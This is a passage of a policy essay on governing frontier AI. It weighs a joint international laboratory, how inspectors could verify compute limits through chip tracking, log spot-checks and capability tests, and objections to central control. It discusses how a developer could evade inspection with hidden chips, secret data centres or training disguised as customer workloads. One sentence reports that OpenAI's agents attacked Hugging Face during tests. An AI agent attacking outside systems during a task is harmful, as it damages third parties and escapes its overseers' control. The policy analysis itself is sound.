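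A joint project would go further by having governments build the most capable models together. Its supporters often point to CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that European countries founded in 1954, but CERN never had to stop anyone from building a rival particle accelerator. A joint AI laboratory would end the race only if its members also banned more advanced work elsewhere, since otherwise it would be another competitor. With such a ban, it could meet every requirement except perhaps representation, which would depend on how members divided the votes. Governments would first have to settle who owned the results. They would also have to decide whether the leading countries gave up their own projects before or after the joint one was working. A similar dispute over timing helped defeat the Baruch Plan.

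### How could inspectors check a limit on compute?

Any treaty on the pace of AI development would need a way to detect cheating. Most proposals focus on compute, because chips are physical objects, a few companies make them, and a very large training run needs a lot of them. An advanced chip such as Nvidia's H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice. At the lower rate, a run of 10²⁶ calculations takes about 2.9 million chip-days. A developer could finish it with 29,000 chips in 100 days, or with 10,000 hidden chips in about 290 days.

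| What inspectors need to know | Possible method | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | Sales records, site visits, electricity use, satellite images | Smuggled chips, and chips sold before records began |
| What the chips are doing | Tamper-resistant logs, or meters on the cables between chips | Some training looks like serving customers |
| Whether the logs are true | Rerunning random parts of a declared run | Reruns may not match exactly, and the code is secret |
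| Whether the limit still works | Regular tests of what models can do | Better algorithms need less compute |

Inspectors can catch a developer that falsifies its training log by rerunning only parts of the training run. If 1 per cent of the log were false, inspectors who checked 300 randomly chosen segments would find at least one false segment 95 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). This works only for runs that the developer has declared, because inspectors would have no log to check from a secret data centre.

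Training a model is also difficult to distinguish from running a finished one. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time producing answers, and chips do much the same work when they serve paying customers. Inspectors who measured only the number of calculations might mistake a popular chatbot for a training run, or miss a training run hidden in a chatbot's workload.

A limit would need regular revision too. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, then after two years developers could do with 10²⁶ calculations what had previously taken nine times as many. A 2025 treaty proposal that aims to prevent superintelligence therefore also restricts research into more efficient training. Inspectors would find this research far harder to monitor than chips, because researchers can work on ideas anywhere.

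Engineers understand the parts of such a system reasonably well, but no two rival governments are publicly known to have tried the whole system. China would have to trust logs from American-designed chips, and both countries would have to let inspectors near their most valuable software without letting them copy it. Inspections could probably catch a very large training run that broke a limit at a known site, but they are much less certain to catch a smaller or well-hidden one.

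### The case for keeping decisions dispersed

All these plans assume that more central control would be an improvement. There are good reasons to doubt it.

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that the knowledge needed for economic decisions is scattered among millions of people, so no central planner can gather it all. Amodei concedes in his June essay that regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs, so their rules can be both burdensome and ineffective. When many companies decide separately, some make mistakes, customers and rivals notice, and others do better. In 2025, ChatGPT's users noticed within days that a new version flattered them too much, while a regulator might have taken months.

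In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard argues that open models would improve safety by letting more people, with a wider range of expertise, find and counter threats, as has happened in cybersecurity. He would regulate how people use AI rather than the models themselves, so that the law deals with actual harm and the people most responsible for it.

The value of many separate attempts depends on whether people can recover from the failures. Suppose five developers each try a different way of controlling a model, and each method has a 30 per cent chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 83 per cent, compared with 30 per cent if a regulator imposed one method on everybody. But if each attempt also carries a 2 per cent risk of an irreversible disaster, five attempts carry a risk of almost 10 per cent. The argument for dispersed choice is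 very good for decisions about a chatbot's tone and much weaker for models that could help someone make a biological weapon.

Regulating only the uses of AI would also miss dangers that appear before customers use a model. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during tests, when the main model involved had no customers. Regulators can instead set a limit on how much danger is acceptable and let each company choose how to meet it, which preserves much of the experimentation that Howard values.

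A second objection is that a body powerful enough to stop any AI project is itself dangerous. It could favour its friends, silence a company that criticised the government, or keep the best models for itself. Such abuse is plausible, since a federal judge found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its views. A worldwide body would be more dangerous, because nobody could move abroad to escape it. A system for monitoring chips could also become a way to monitor the people who use them.

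ARI tries to limit the danger with narrow grounds for action, quick court review and an expiry date nine years after the law takes effect. These safeguards would help against an administration that obeys judges, but less against one that ignores rulings or gets its way informally before any order reaches a court.

Supporters of regulation can also reply that power over frontier AI is already concentrated in a few companies, two of which have founders whom nobody can easily outvote. Giving a court, a regulator and an inside supervisor each the ability to halt a model would spread power more widely than it is now. The risk is that any of them could block a good model by mistake, the reverse of the unilateralist's curse. That risk seems acceptable for a temporary halt, because a wrong decision delays the model by a few weeks. It is much harder to justify for a single global laboratory, because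 no competitor could correct its mistakes.

The third objection is that rules protect the companies that are already ahead. According to The Logic, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, warned in 2023 that regulation would leave a few companies from the American West Coast and China in control of AI platforms. The arithmetic supports him, because a compliance programme that costs $10 million a year would take about 0.015 per cent of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but 20 per cent of the revenue of a start-up that earns $50 million.

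LeCun's employer had an interest in light rules for open models, just as Anthropic and OpenAI may have an interest in strict ones. But the large companies don't all want the same thing. OpenAI opposes giving CAISI the power to block a release, Amodei wants the government to have that power, and Zuckerberg fought a federal regulator.

The $100 million threshold in ARI's plan would exempt most start-ups. Khan doubts that a threshold solves the problem, because a small company would still have to pay for audits and evaluations just as it tried to catch up with the leaders. Public money could pay for a newcomer's first evaluations, and a government that tested models itself could charge small companies less. Without such help, a start-up that had spent $99 million on training would have a good reason to stay below the threshold.
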